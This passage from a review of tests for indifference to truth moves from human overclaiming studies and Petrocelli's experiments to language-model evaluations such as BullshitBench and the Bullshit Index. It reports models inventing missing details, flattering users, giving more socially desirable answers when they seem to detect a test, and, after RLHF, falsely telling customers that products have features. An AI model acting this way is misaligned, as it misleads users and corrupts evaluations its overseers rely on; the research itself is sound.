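The formulas assume that every item produces some feeling of familiarity, usually a stronger one if the item is real, and that people claim to know an item when the feeling exceeds their personal threshold. The accuracy score, d′, is the distance between the average feeling for real items and the average for invented ones. At 0, a person can't tell them apart. The bias score, c, shows where the threshold lies relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means that the person needs a fairly strong feeling before saying "yes", and a negative c means that a weak one is enough. (Paulhus and colleagues reverse the sign of c, so that a high score means more overclaiming.)

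Suppose Ana and Ben each claim to know 80 per cent of the real items, but Ana claims 5 per cent of the invented ones and Ben claims 30 per cent. The corresponding z-scores are z(.80) = 0.842, z(.05) = −1.645 and z(.30) = −0.524. Ana's d′ is 0.842 + 1.645 ≈ 2.49, and her c is −(0.842 − 1.645)/2 ≈ +.40. The table adds a third person, Cora, who knows much less.

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
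| Ana | .80 | .05 | 2.49 | +.40 |
| Ben | .80 | .30 | 1.37 | −.16 |
| Cora | .40 | .30 | 0.27 | +.39 |

Ana is better than Ben at telling real items from invented ones, and she is also more cautious. Cora claims as many invented items as Ben does, but her c is almost the same as Ana's. This is because c depends on how much a person claims overall, and Cora recognises few of the real items.

Paulhus and colleagues chose c because the plain false-alarm rate often rises with the hit rate, and so mixes overclaiming with real knowledge. But in their first main study, with 137 students, their bias score also had a small positive relationship with IQ (a standardised coefficient of .17, against .52 for accuracy). For detecting indifference to truth, the plain false-alarm rate may be more useful, since it is based only on claims that cannot be true.

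A seven-point rating also needs a cutoff for what counts as a claim. Paulhus and colleagues calculated both scores six times, first counting any rating above 0 as a claim, then any rating above 1, and so on, and averaged the results. With the cutoff at 0, the students claimed some familiarity with 44 per cent of the real items and 25 per cent of the invented ones.

### Three imaginary mathematical concepts

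A much larger study, *Bullshitters. Who Are They and What Do We Know about Their Lives?* (Jerrim, Parker and Shure, 2019), uses data from PISA, an international survey of the school skills of 15-year-olds. It covers 40,550 pupils from nine English-speaking countries, counting the parts of the United Kingdom separately. In 2012 these pupils rated their familiarity with 16 mathematical terms. Thirteen were real, such as "polygon" and "cosine", and three were fake: "proper number", "subjunctive scaling" and "declarative fraction". The researchers combined the ratings of the three fake terms into a "bullshit scale".

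Boys scored higher than girls, pupils from advantaged families higher than those from disadvantaged ones, and North Americans higher than Europeans. The researchers then compared high and low scorers, controlling for test results, family background and school. High scorers were more confident that they could do tasks such as calculating a car's petrol consumption. They also described themselves as more persevering and more popular. Agreeing with every statement would not easily produce this pattern, because some statements were unflattering, such as "I feel lonely at school".

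The journal version, *Overclaiming. An international investigation using PISA data* (2023), renames the scale and drops the word "bullshit" from the title. This is an improvement, since three familiarity ratings can't show whether a pupil cared about the truth. The article also reports that pupils in the middle half of the scale often claimed to know "proper number" but not the other two terms, perhaps because they read the list too quickly. A pupil who had learned about proper fractions might also honestly think that proper numbers exist. The researchers therefore compare only the top and bottom quarters.

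### Whether overclaimers believe their claims

Someone who claims to know what a declarative fraction is may be faking, in which case he knows that the claim is false. He may also not know that it is false, because he overestimates his own knowledge or half remembers a similar term.

Paulhus and colleagues had their 137 students complete one questionnaire about exaggerations that people honestly believe and another about deliberate attempts to look good. Bias was related to the first (.30) and to narcissism (.35), but not reliably to the second (−.15). These results suggest self-deception rather than faking. However, later researchers have questioned the validity of the inventory that contains both questionnaires. Littrell and colleagues also used this inventory and, for that reason, declined to interpret their results from it.

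Two further experiments tested whether overclaiming changes with circumstances. In one, 239 students rated 90 items. Some read that certain items did not exist, while the others read only that certain items were very difficult. The warned students overclaimed less. In the other, 76 students completed one short version honestly and then a second while trying to make as positive an impression as possible. Overclaiming rose, even though the researchers had warned everyone about the invented items and the answers were anonymous.

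People can adjust how much they claim, but the results don't settle whether overclaimers are normally faking. An honest person who learns that some items are invented would sensibly want a stronger feeling of familiarity before saying "yes". The students who tried to make a good impression had been told to fake, so their results show how faking changes the score but little about why people overclaim when nobody has told them to.

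Later work has mostly weakened the case that overclaiming measures dishonesty. *Overclaiming. An international investigation using PISA data* reviews several of these studies. Two found a weaker link with narcissism or similar traits than Paulhus and colleagues had, and one found that overclaiming was related to openness to experience but not to honesty and humility. Another, with 897 children in Germany, found no strong link with either honesty or cognitive ability, and recommended looking instead at metacognition, or how people judge their own knowledge.

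*Does the Over-Claiming Questionnaire measure over-claiming?*, by Ludeke and Makransky, tested the technique more directly with 704 adults. If overclaimers misrepresent themselves in general, they should rate their own personality more favourably than their acquaintances do, and their own ability more favourably than a test would justify. Paulhus and colleagues had found modest relationships of this kind (.22 and .25). Ludeke and Makransky found minimal support for these relationships in their sample, which was five times as large and drawn from the general community.

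Memory errors are the hardest explanation for overclaiming to rule out. Signal detection analysis treats a false alarm as a feeling of familiarity strong enough to pass a threshold, which describes an honest mistake as well as a boast. In a small early study of 44 students, those who overclaimed in one subject also tended to do so in others, and scores taken eight weeks apart had a correlation of .80. The tendency therefore seems stable, but this could be because some people are consistently boastful or because they are consistently poor at noticing that a term is new.

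Invented items also cannot detect people who know the truth and disregard it. Better scoring could not fix this, because nobody can know the truth about an invented term such as "subjunctive scaling". The items can detect the kind of shop assistant who guesses that headphones are waterproof and presents the guess as knowledge, but not the kind who has read the specification and ignores it.

### The link with self-reported bullshitting

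If overclaiming is a kind of bullshitting, people who say they bullshit often should overclaim more. In Littrell and colleagues' studies, the correlations between the two measures ranged from .15 to .26, so they share about 2 to 7 per cent of their variation. The highest correlation, which is also the easiest to interpret, is with the number of invented items that people claimed to know in the first study.

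The third study's correlations (.18 and .15 for persuasive bullshitting) depend on a questionable formula. The researchers subtracted the hit rate from the false-alarm rate, so Ana would score −.75, Ben −.50 and Cora −.10. Someone who denied knowing any of the items would score 0 and count as a bigger overclaimer than all three. The formula measures how badly people distinguish real items from invented ones. The small correlations may therefore arise partly because persuasive bullshitters knew less about politics, which would fit their lower scores on cognitive ability (−.31).

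It also changes how we should read the negative partial correlation between evasive bullshitting and overclaiming, which the researchers used to separate the two subscales. Evasive people may be modest about what they know, or they may just recognise more real political terms. In the same study, people who agreed or disagreed with an invented political proposition also had to write their reasons. Asking for reasons is a good idea, because an invented argument is much harder to explain as a slip of memory than a ticked box. But the researchers set aside the length of these texts as a further measure, and their score counted only whether people had claimed an opinion.

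The Slovak study by Janičík and Čavojová, which found no link, used c but described high scores as more overclaiming when they indicate caution. The scores correlated at −.82 with how familiar people said they were with the four invented concepts. Reversing the sign leaves correlations of only .03 and .01 with persuasive and evasive bullshitting, so the main conclusion still holds. The total of familiarity ratings for the invented concepts correlated slightly more strongly with persuasive bullshitting, at .09. With 390 people, that is compatible with a true correlation between about −.01 and .19, so a link as weak as .15 remains possible.

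Janičík and Čavojová measured bullshitting ability by each participant's most convincing written explanation of an invented concept. People with better verbal ability wrote more convincing explanations (.35), and raters thought that people who wrote convincing explanations were more intelligent (.87). But the participants were following the researchers' instructions. The task measures how well people can explain a concept that doesn't exist, and a careful person with a large vocabulary may do it very well.

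Other scales with "bullshit" in their names measure the listener. In the Bullshit Receptivity Scale, which Pennycook and colleagues introduced in 2015 in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, people rate the profundity of sentences that a computer has assembled from buzzwords. *Bullshit Makes the Art Grow Profounder*, by Turpin, Walker and colleagues, reproduces the instructions, which tell people that the statements come from relevant websites and ask them to think about what each might mean. *The Corporate Bullshit Receptivity Scale* (Littrell, 2026) applied the idea to office jargon in four studies with 1,018 people. Those more receptive to the jargon tended to do worse on analytic thinking and work-related decisions. Everyone in such a test judges the same kind of empty sentence, so differences in scores reflect how easily people are impressed. An honest person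 may therefore score higher than a habitual bullshitter who is good at spotting nonsense.

### Changing what people know and who is listening

In 2018 John Petrocelli, a psychologist at Wake Forest University, published two experiments on the conditions that lead people to bullshit. He defined bullshitting as communicating with little or no concern for truth, evidence or established knowledge. In *Communicative Climate Change*, his summary for Science Trends, he wrote that "Pluto is a planet" counts as bullshit only if the speaker doesn't care whether it is true. Petrocelli therefore needed to find out how people had arrived at their statements.

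Petrocelli recruited 594 participants online for the first experiment. They read that a man named Jim had withdrawn from a city council election, and they listed five possible reasons why. They thought the study was about how people explain each other's behaviour. *The results are in from the first study* (Jarrett, 2018) describes the three conditions that Petrocelli varied. He gave half of the participants 13 facts about Jim beforehand, such as that Jim liked to be admired. He told half that they didn't have to list any reasons if they didn't want to, and he told half that judges who knew Jim extremely well would score their answers.

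Afterwards, participants reviewed their reasons and rated how much they had been concerned with genuine evidence and established knowledge. Petrocelli treated low concern as bullshitting. He avoided the word itself because, as Poynter (2018) quotes him, people have "widely varying beliefs about what constitutes bullshit" and seem unlikely to admit to it.

Participants reported more bullshitting when they had no facts about Jim, when they felt obliged to give an opinion and when they did not expect knowledgeable judges. Obligation had the strongest effect, according to Quartz's *Are you inadvertently encouraging your colleagues to bullshit you?* People who felt obliged to answer bullshitted only slightly less for judges who knew Jim than for judges who didn't. Those who were free to say nothing and expected knowledgeable judges bullshitted least.

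In the second experiment, Petrocelli asked students for their views on affirmative action, nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Poynter reports that there were 234 students, and Quartz reports 180. Petrocelli told one group nothing about who would read their answers. He told the others to expect a sociology professor, expert in these issues, who agreed with them, disagreed with them or had not revealed a view. Students reported the least bullshitting when they expected a professor who disagreed with them, and more when they expected one who agreed or were told nothing about the reader. *What Makes Us Okay With Bullshitting?* (Schley, 2018) reports that an expert whose view they did not know also made them more careful.

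Of the human tests, these experiments come closest to measuring a disregard for evidence. The ratings are about particular statements people have just made, whereas the Bullshitting Frequency Scale measures their general habits. The experiments also measure how people use evidence rather than whether they are right. Petrocelli assigned the conditions at random, so he could change the audience without changing what people knew. If people take more care when they expect a critical reader, their care depends on whether they expect to be challenged as well as on how much they know.

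Changing how much people knew about Jim is less informative. Participants given 13 facts had some evidence to consider, while the others had almost none and were asked for *possible* reasons. A guess is not bullshit when everyone understands that it is a guess, and some of these participants may have speculated honestly and then truthfully reported that they had no evidence.

The measure also relies on self-report, and Jarrett regrets the lack of an objective marker of bullshitting. Students who expected a hostile professor may have thought harder about the evidence, or may only have wanted to seem as if they had. Petrocelli could have added a behavioural check by telling some participants that Jim loved attention and others that he hated it, then comparing their explanations. If the explanations were the same whatever participants had been told, that would be good evidence of indifference.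 This check would be close to the counterfactual test that Stokke and Fallis propose.

Later experiments suggest that the audience's effect is not very reliable. Petrocelli, Watson and Hirt (2020), in *Self-Regulatory Aspects of Bullshitting and Bullshit Detection*, found that people held back only if they expected to have to justify their statements and had enough self-control left. Connolly (2022), in *The Roles of Expert Power and Legitimate Power in Bullshitting Behavior*, assigned 208 students to different kinds of power over others or to a control group. Expecting to have to justify themselves reduced self-reported bullshitting in the control group, made no difference to students with expert power, and increased it among students with formal authority. An earlier study by Connolly and Petrocelli had found a reduction only among people with high power. A person's concern for evidence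 may therefore depend heavily on the situation, and a single test under one kind of pressure could easily misjudge it.

Petrocelli's experiments also can't separate bullshitting from concealment. Nobody in the first experiment knew why Jim had withdrawn, so nobody could hide the reason. In the second, one student might suppress a fact he knew would damage his case, and another might never think about the facts. Both could truthfully report little concern for evidence. A careful liar might report great concern, because he had to know the evidence well to argue around it. To tell these people apart, an experimenter would need questions with known answers and a private record of what each person believed before hearing about any audience. That is difficult with people, who remember their first answer and may repeat it to be consistent.

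## Giving the human instruments to language models

Petrocelli's kind of experiment is in some ways easier to run on language models than on people. A chatbot normally starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones, so experimenters can ask it the same question hundreds of times, changing only the supposed audience, without earlier answers influencing later ones, which is impossible with people. Overclaiming tests also transfer if the invented items are new. Questionnaires transfer least well, because they need a respondent that can observe and report its own conduct.

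### Asking a model how often it exaggerates

A person filling in the Bullshitting Frequency Scale can recall real conversations, however unreliably, but a chatbot in a new conversation has none to recall, so its answer has to come from training. That training includes many texts in which people describe themselves, and usually a later stage in which developers teach the model to present a particular character.

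Speed (2023), in *Assessing the nature of large language models*, ran into this problem when giving personality questionnaires to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Speed first had to ask it to pretend it was not an AI. When asked what it was doing, GPT-3.5 sometimes replied that it had created a persona from positive human traits, and sometimes that it was answering as it thought a human would. On either account, the ratings do not describe GPT-3.5 itself.

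Newer models answer such questions more readily. *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (Prama, Beauregard and colleagues, September 2026) had 22 models rate themselves from 0 to 100 on 464 pairs of opposite traits, such as kind and cruel, with instructions to describe their typical conduct rather than their ideals. Nearly all the models rated themselves close to "knowledgeable" and "competent", and most rated themselves closer to "real" than to "fake".

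The researchers also checked whether each model's ratings were related to one another in the same way as people's ratings of fictional characters. They predicted each rating from the other 463 and correlated the predictions with the actual ratings. The correlations were between .76 and .87 for the commercial models and below .5 for the open ones. Llama 4, for example, rated itself as kind and respectful but also as traitorous.

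A model's self-ratings can be consistent and still be wrong. Prama and colleagues contrast the ratings with known failures, including court filings that cited cases invented by ChatGPT and Google Bard. But they did not measure how the 22 models they studied behave, and Bard is not among those models. Their better point is that the same training produces both the self-ratings and the failures. If developers reward answers that sound reliable, they will probably get a model that also describes itself as reliable.

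This is especially awkward for measuring indifference to truth. Suppose that nothing a model claims depends on what it takes to be true. "I rarely exaggerate" is one of its claims, so that does not depend on the truth either. How much we learn from the answer depends on the ratio

P(says "rarely" | indifferent) / P(says "rarely" | truthful)

If training has made "rarely" the favoured reply, both kinds of model might give it 90 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the answer doesn't help us tell them apart. A habitual liar's answer can be more informative because it still depends on the fact he is hiding. For example, Landes's friend always understates how much he sleeps, but his answer still depends on the real amount.

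The ratio need not be 1. If truthful models more often admitted to exaggerating, and said "rarely" only 60 per cent of the time, the same reply would be weak evidence *for* indifference, with a ratio of 1.5. But a researcher could learn those percentages only by testing models already known to be indifferent or truthful. The argument also assumes that a model indifferent to truth is also indifferent when it describes itself. A model might be careless about history and still describe its own behaviour correctly, so it is worth checking how well such descriptions predict behaviour.

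### Self-descriptions and behaviour

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 chat models questionnaires on personality and self-control, followed by tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (giving in to the user's opinion). About 24 per cent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent went in the direction found in people, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its self-rated agreeableness but had almost no effect on its sycophancy.

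This was a hard test because broad personality traits predict specific actions poorly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed .20. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore used items about the exact behaviour they would then measure, such as how carefully the model intended to turn over cards in a particular game. They ran 11 models under 54 combinations of settings and instructions and correlated each model's answers with its behaviour across those runs.

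| Task | Correlation, same conversation | Correlation, separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

Within one conversation, the questionnaire and the model's answers stay in its context, so they can influence what it does next. This seems to explain the result for sycophancy. The models described their intentions fairly consistently in both set-ups (.59), but their behaviour changed once the questionnaire was no longer in the conversation. On implicit bias, runs in which the model stated a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more stereotyped answers.

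The result for honesty is the most encouraging, but only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3.3 70B, kept a reliable positive link across conversations when the researchers pooled the tasks. The study also measures honesty as calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A salesman may know how sure he is that the headphones aren't waterproof and still tell the customer that they are. So these self-reports may help predict overconfidence, but they don't show whether a model would disregard its own confidence estimates when given an incentive to mislead.

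### Whether the items measure the same thing

Comparing a model's score with a person's requires measurement invariance, which *Position* (2025), a paper calling for tests designed specifically for AI, explains as the items measuring the same thing in both groups. In the usual model behind factor analysis, the answer to item *i* is

xᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢη + εᵢ

where η is the respondent's tendency to bullshit, λᵢ is how strongly the item reflects it, τᵢ is a baseline and εᵢ is noise. Suppose λ is 0.8 for both a person and a model, but training has lowered the model's baseline from 2 to 1.2. If both have a tendency of 1, the person will average 2.8 and the model 2.0. The model will look more honest although the two have the same tendency.

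*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews several ways in which invariance fails. In one study, Dorner and co-workers gave a standard personality inventory to three models. The models tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites, by up to 1.5 scale points. The expected five factors did not appear, and the fit was far below acceptable even where Cronbach's alpha looked good. This is a particular problem for the Bullshitting Frequency Scale because all twelve of its items run in the same direction, so a model that favoured high numbers would get both a high bullshitting score and an excellent alpha.

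The same review describes work by Salecha and co-workers, who found that as models answered more items, their answers became more socially desirable, by up to 1.2 standard deviations. The models apparently detected that they were being tested, and the effect was stronger in more capable models. Asking each item in a separate conversation should reduce the problem, though a single odd question may also look like a test.

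Some human factor structures do reappear. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) examines models as stand-ins for survey respondents and compares factors using a congruence coefficient,

φ = Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² · Σyᵢ²)

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the loadings of item *i* in people and in models. A value of 1 means that the two patterns match perfectly. A work-performance questionnaire averaged .83, far above the .37 expected by chance, and all 30 models that could be analysed beat chance. A work-engagement questionnaire averaged slightly higher, at .86, but chance alone would give .76, and ten of 37 models did no better than chance.

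The models also tended to merge subscales that people keep apart. On average, they failed to separate 7.7 of 11.4 pairs, compared with 4 of 12 for people. This would probably be a serious problem for the Bullshitting Frequency Scale, since even in people its two halves overlap heavily with each other and with lying. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that a collapsed factor structure is a strong sign that even the most basic equivalence between people and models may not hold.

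*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) analysed 50 models' responses to 45 questionnaires, presented one item at a time, and found that the models differed mainly along one dimension. A new bullshitting scale might therefore mostly measure that dimension again. To show discriminant validity, the scale would have to predict actual bullshitting better than that dimension does.

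### Overclaiming and contamination

Speed also gave GPT-3.5 the Over-Claiming Questionnaire, hoping to measure how readily the model made things up. GPT-3.5 scored perfectly twice, far better than the students Paulhus and colleagues had tested, so Speed dropped the measure.

A perfect score may reflect knowledge, but it may also reflect contamination, meaning that the test was in the training data. The questionnaire was twenty years old at the time. Even a name that occurs only in articles about fake items is familiar to a model trained on those articles, which also identify the name as fake. The same could now be true of "declarative fraction" and the other two invented terms from the PISA survey.

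Speed did not consider contamination a major concern, because many of the tests were hard to find and GPT-3.5's answers varied a lot between sessions. The second reason does not apply to GPT-3.5's overclaiming scores, which did not vary. Speed also asked the models whether they had seen certain puzzles before and found no relation between their replies and their success. This is also weak evidence against contamination, because a model may claim to have seen something it has not, which is what overclaiming tests measure.

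New items avoid the problem until someone publishes them. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) generated names that resemble real ones and filtered out any that overlapped with existing entities. One statement places the city of Norminsk in Jamoates. They compared these statements with familiar fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*.

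Dies and colleagues put 100 invented statements into a prompt as though they were true, then asked 21 models about real facts. The models often rejected more than half of the true statements they had previously accepted, and newly invented material generally had a larger effect than familiar fiction. A tester should therefore put each invented item in its own conversation, because false alarms on later items may otherwise partly reflect the earlier ones.

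An invented name can be new and still sound fake, so novelty alone isn't enough. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) separates names that sound fake, such as "Karvistan", from names that can be recognized as fake only with knowledge of the world. A model could reject the first kind by its spelling and still accept the second. An overclaiming test needs plenty of the second kind, along with obscure real names that sound as odd as the invented ones.

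The scoring used for overclaiming transfers easily to language models. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), researchers asked a model to check wrong answers to 1,929 trivia questions and calculated the same d′ and c that psychologists use. Some of the wrong answers were plausible and others came from an unrelated field. Unlike an invented term, a trivia question has a true answer that the model may know, so such questions could reveal disregard for a known truth if the experimenter also gave the model a reason to disregard it.

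### BullshitBench

The best-known current test of this kind is BullshitBench, by Peter Gostev. Its second version has 100 nonsensical questions in software, finance, law, medicine and physics, written with 13 techniques. The project page, *BullshitBench v2* (petergpt), lists one technique as "plausible_nonexistent_framework", which is close to a classic overclaiming item. Most questions combine real terms in ways that make no sense. Three AI models grade each reply green if it clearly rejects the question, amber if it points out a problem but still works with the premise, and red if it treats the question as valid.

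Gostev's write-up for Arena, a platform that compares AI models, covers 88 combinations of models and settings from early 2026.

| Model | Clear rejections |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| Mistral Large | 2% |

More reasoning before answering did not reliably help, and in several model families it made results worse. Gostev suggests that developers train reasoning models to solve whatever problem they receive, so the models use extra reasoning to build an answer rather than question the premise. That would be a kind of indifference to truth, but the scores can't confirm it.

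The treatment of amber replies is disputed. Ashita Orbis' *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"*, a reanalysis of 8,000 responses, found no sign that the Claude judge favoured Claude models. It does, however, criticise the scoring for giving a model that flags the nonsense and then tries to be helpful no more credit than one that notices nothing. That is true of the headline percentages, though the project page also publishes average scores that give partial credit. In a 2026 talk summarised by AI Engineer, Gostev counts both amber and red replies as going along with the question, because an answer can open with a doubt and then support the premise for the rest of its length.

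Gostev's grouping makes sense for someone who wants reliable advice. For diagnosing indifference, the amber replies may be the most interesting, because they show that the model detected a problem and continued anyway. In May 2026, the chat version of GPT-5.5 gave 34 green replies, 39 amber and 27 red. It therefore detected a problem in at least 73 of the 100 questions, though counting only green replies would give 34.

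BullshitBench also has no sensible questions, so it measures false alarms but not hits, and a model that rejected every question would score 100 per cent. Adding an equally technical but answerable question for each nonsensical one would let researchers calculate d′ and c, and so separate a model's ability to tell the two kinds of question apart from a general tendency to object.

### What a false alarm can mean

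Even with perfect controls, an overclaiming test would not show why a model accepts something false. Suppose three models give a customer the same advice about an accounting standard that does not exist. The first is ignorant: it has seen many similar names and has no information indicating that this one is fake. The second is indifferent: it has some internal sign that the name is unfamiliar, but would give the same confident advice whether or not the standard existed. The third is concealing what it knows: it internally represents the standard as fake but recommends it because its instructions reward a sale.

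A correct rejection of the standard is also ambiguous, because the model may have checked the name against what it knows, or its developers may have trained it to challenge technical questions. Asking again without the sales instructions may identify the third model, but this requires evidence of what each model treats as true when it has no reason to mislead.

### Changing the situation

Petrocelli varied whether people had to give an opinion, how much they knew and who would judge them. An experimenter can write all three conditions into a prompt, and can also score a model's answers directly instead of relying on self-report.

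Allowing models to leave an answer blank has the largest effect in the available studies. *Calling the AI bluff*, from the marketplace Earn Honest Dollar, reports a small test of 16 models from September 2026. The models had to extract details such as a price or an author from web pages. The pages came in pairs that differed by a single row, so only one of each pair showed the answer. Both contained a tempting wrong answer, such as an old price. Without further guidance, the models filled in 70.7 per cent of the missing details. When the prompt told them to leave missing fields empty and not to guess, this fell to 20.2 per cent. GPT-6 Luna's inventions, for example, fell from 25 in 36 pages to 5.

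Many of the original errors therefore occurred even though the models were able to see that the detail was missing. This makes ignorance a less likely explanation, but it is not necessarily evidence of indifference, since a model might take a request for a price as a request for the best available estimate. The added sentence also combined permission to leave a blank with an order not to guess, and testing each separately would show which one mattered. The marketplace ran each model only once per condition, so small differences between models mean little, but the overall drop is too large to be chance.

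The twin pages also provide a behavioural check that Petrocelli's first experiment lacked. If a model reports the same price whether or not the page shows it, its answer doesn't depend on the evidence. This comparison takes very little effort to run with models, and experimenters could extend it to pages that show different prices.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) removed the crucial detail from 142 factual questions to vary how much information a model had. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became a question about the tribe of "this chief". Their preregistered study tested five open models. When the detail was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time and otherwise guessed, and their error rate rose from 39 to 52 per cent. Of the wrong answers to incomplete questions, 27 per cent included a hedge,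 not reliably more than the 22 per cent for complete questions. Only 6 per cent of the answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned the missing information first.

These models resemble the shop assistant who passes off a guess as knowledge, although the instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged hedging. Overall, hedging predicted errors only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of .56. Readers would struggle to tell from the wording alone which answers were guesses.

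Sadi and colleagues also asked each model 50 harmless medical questions with no introduction, or with an opening in which the user claimed to be a patient, a physician or a pharmacology researcher. Answers averaged 188 words for the anonymous user and between 259 and 268 for the others. The models did not write more for the physician than for the patient. On a separate set of safety questions, users who claimed to be physicians or researchers received about as many warnings as anonymous users, although the team had predicted they would receive fewer.

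So the models responded to the introduction, but the length of their answers did not depend on the asker's expertise. But this is not a fair replication of Petrocelli's audience effect. A longer answer may contain more evidence or more padding, and the researchers did not score completeness as planned. A user who says "as a physician" also gives no sign of disagreeing with the answer or intending to check it, unlike the hostile professor in Petrocelli's second experiment.

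A closer test would ask a model questions with known answers, telling it in some conversations, but not in others, that an expert will compare its answer with the records. If the warning improved accuracy, the model must have been able to do better without it, so ignorance could not explain all of its errors. The model could be checking facts that it otherwise disregards, or revealing facts that it otherwise hides. The warning might also make the model treat the conversation as a test, so the experimenter should include a version in which the model is told that its spelling will be checked just as formally. If that improved accuracy just as much, the improvement would probably come from the model treating the conversation as a test, not from expecting its facts to be checked.

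## The Bullshit Index

Overclaiming tests and tests that vary the audience use only a model's answers, whereas the Bullshit Index compares what the model tells the user with an estimate of what it believes. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the index as a measure of indifference to truth. The weaker the connection between a model's beliefs and its claims, the higher its score. The paper's experiments show convincingly that one kind of training can weaken that connection. The score is much less useful for telling whether the trained model is indifferent to the truth or lying.

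### How the index works

Suppose a shop's chatbot has just answered a customer's question about whether a television has an OLED screen. To estimate what the chatbot believes, the researchers ask it whether the television has the feature, with the options (1) yes and (2) no. They tell it to reply with a single digit, then read off the probability it assigns to each. If "1" gets 80 per cent and "2" gets 20 per cent, the belief *p* is .8.

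To find out what the chatbot claimed, they give the conversation to a language model acting as a judge. The judge reports whether the chatbot said that the television has the feature, that it lacks the feature, or that the matter is uncertain. In the formula, the claim *y* can only be 1 (the chatbot asserts the feature) or 0. The index is then

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where *r* is the correlation between beliefs and claims over many conversations. When one of the two variables is binary, as here, the correlation simplifies to

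r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(q(1 − q))

where M₁ is the average belief in the statements that the model asserted, M₀ is the average belief in those it denied, *s* is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and *q* is the share of statements that it asserted.

This example uses eight statements, each describing a good feature of a product. Each speaker believes four of them with probability .9 and the other four with probability .1. The table shows how several speakers would score on the Bullshit Index.

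| Speaker | Calls true, of the 4 believed | Calls true, of the 4 disbelieved | r | BI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Says the opposite every time | 0 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Seller who admits one flaw | 4 | 3 | .38 | .62 |
| Says "true" to all but one, picked at random | 3 | 4 | −.38 | .62 |
| Seller who admits nothing | 4 | 4 | undefined | undefined |

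The second speaker scores 0 because the formula ignores the sign of the correlation. Liang and colleagues intended this. On the project page of *Machine Bullshit* (2025), they explain that a correlation near −1 means systematic lying, and they warn in the paper that a low score does not necessarily mean truthfulness. This fits Frankfurt's view that a liar has to keep track of the truth. But hardly anybody lies by saying the opposite of everything they believe. A seller who did so, for example, would deny the product's good features as well as its faults.

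The seller who admits one flaw is a far more realistic liar. He asserts seven of the eight statements, with an average belief of .557, and denies one that he believes at .1. The standard deviation is .4, so

r = (.557 − .1) / .4 × √(7/8 × 1/8) ≈ .38

and his score is about .62. He knowingly misstates three facts, and the one time he says "no" he is right. Yet his score is closer to the coin-tosser's than to that of the liar who reverses everything.

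The lowest score anyone can get by denying one statement in eight is .62. The fifth speaker gets the same score, although his single "no" happened to be about a feature he believed the product had. Over many statements, a speaker who placed his rare denials at random would score close to 1, but over a few he can get the same score as the seller. Small samples distort the coin-tosser's score too. Chance usually produces some correlation, so a speaker who really tossed a coin for each of eight statements would average about .70 rather than 1.

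The index is undefined for the seller who admits nothing. He always makes the same claim, and without variation in the claims, the formula for *r* gives zero divided by zero. This is a limitation because saying "yes" to everything is the simplest way to sell.

The index does not distinguish one-directional lying from indifference. A high score for sellers could be defended, since Stokke and Fallis would class a seller like Louise as bullshitting as well as lying. But Jerry, who is only lying, would also score high on questions about his evening.

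Two percentages would be more informative than the index because they would show the direction of the falsehoods. One is the share of disbelieved statements that the speaker asserts, and the other is the share of believed statements that he denies. The seller who admits one flaw gets 75 and 0 per cent, the coin-tosser gets 50 and 50, and the speaker who reverses everything gets 100 and 100. Someone who says "yes" to everything gets 100 and 0 whether he is selling something or not listening. To tell these apart, a tester would need questions on which the speaker gains nothing by saying "yes".

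### The Marketplace experiment

The main experiment closely resembles the shop with the five sales assistants. A customer chooses among three products of one kind, such as televisions, and can see only their prices. The chatbot has a table of eight features for each product. The customer names one required feature and asks which products have it.

Liang and colleagues varied whether the chatbot's table listed that feature as present, absent or not specified for the cheapest of the three products. They chose the cheapest because customers are happiest if it has what they want, which gives the chatbot a reason to say "yes". They ran all three versions of 1,200 scenarios, 3,600 in total, on two small Meta models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF. The chatbot's instructions contain the answer, so a false "yes" about an absent feature is hard to explain by missing knowledge.

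The results for Llama-3-8b, in per cent of conversations, were as follows.

| Feature in the chatbot's table | "Yes", before | "Uncertain", before | "No", before | "Yes", after | "Uncertain", after | "No", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5 | 8.8 | 3.7 | 97.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Not specified | 20.9 | 62.3 | 16.8 | 84.5 | 9.7 | 5.8 |
| Absent | 11.8 | 26.3 | 61.9 | 67.9 | 6.3 | 25.8 |

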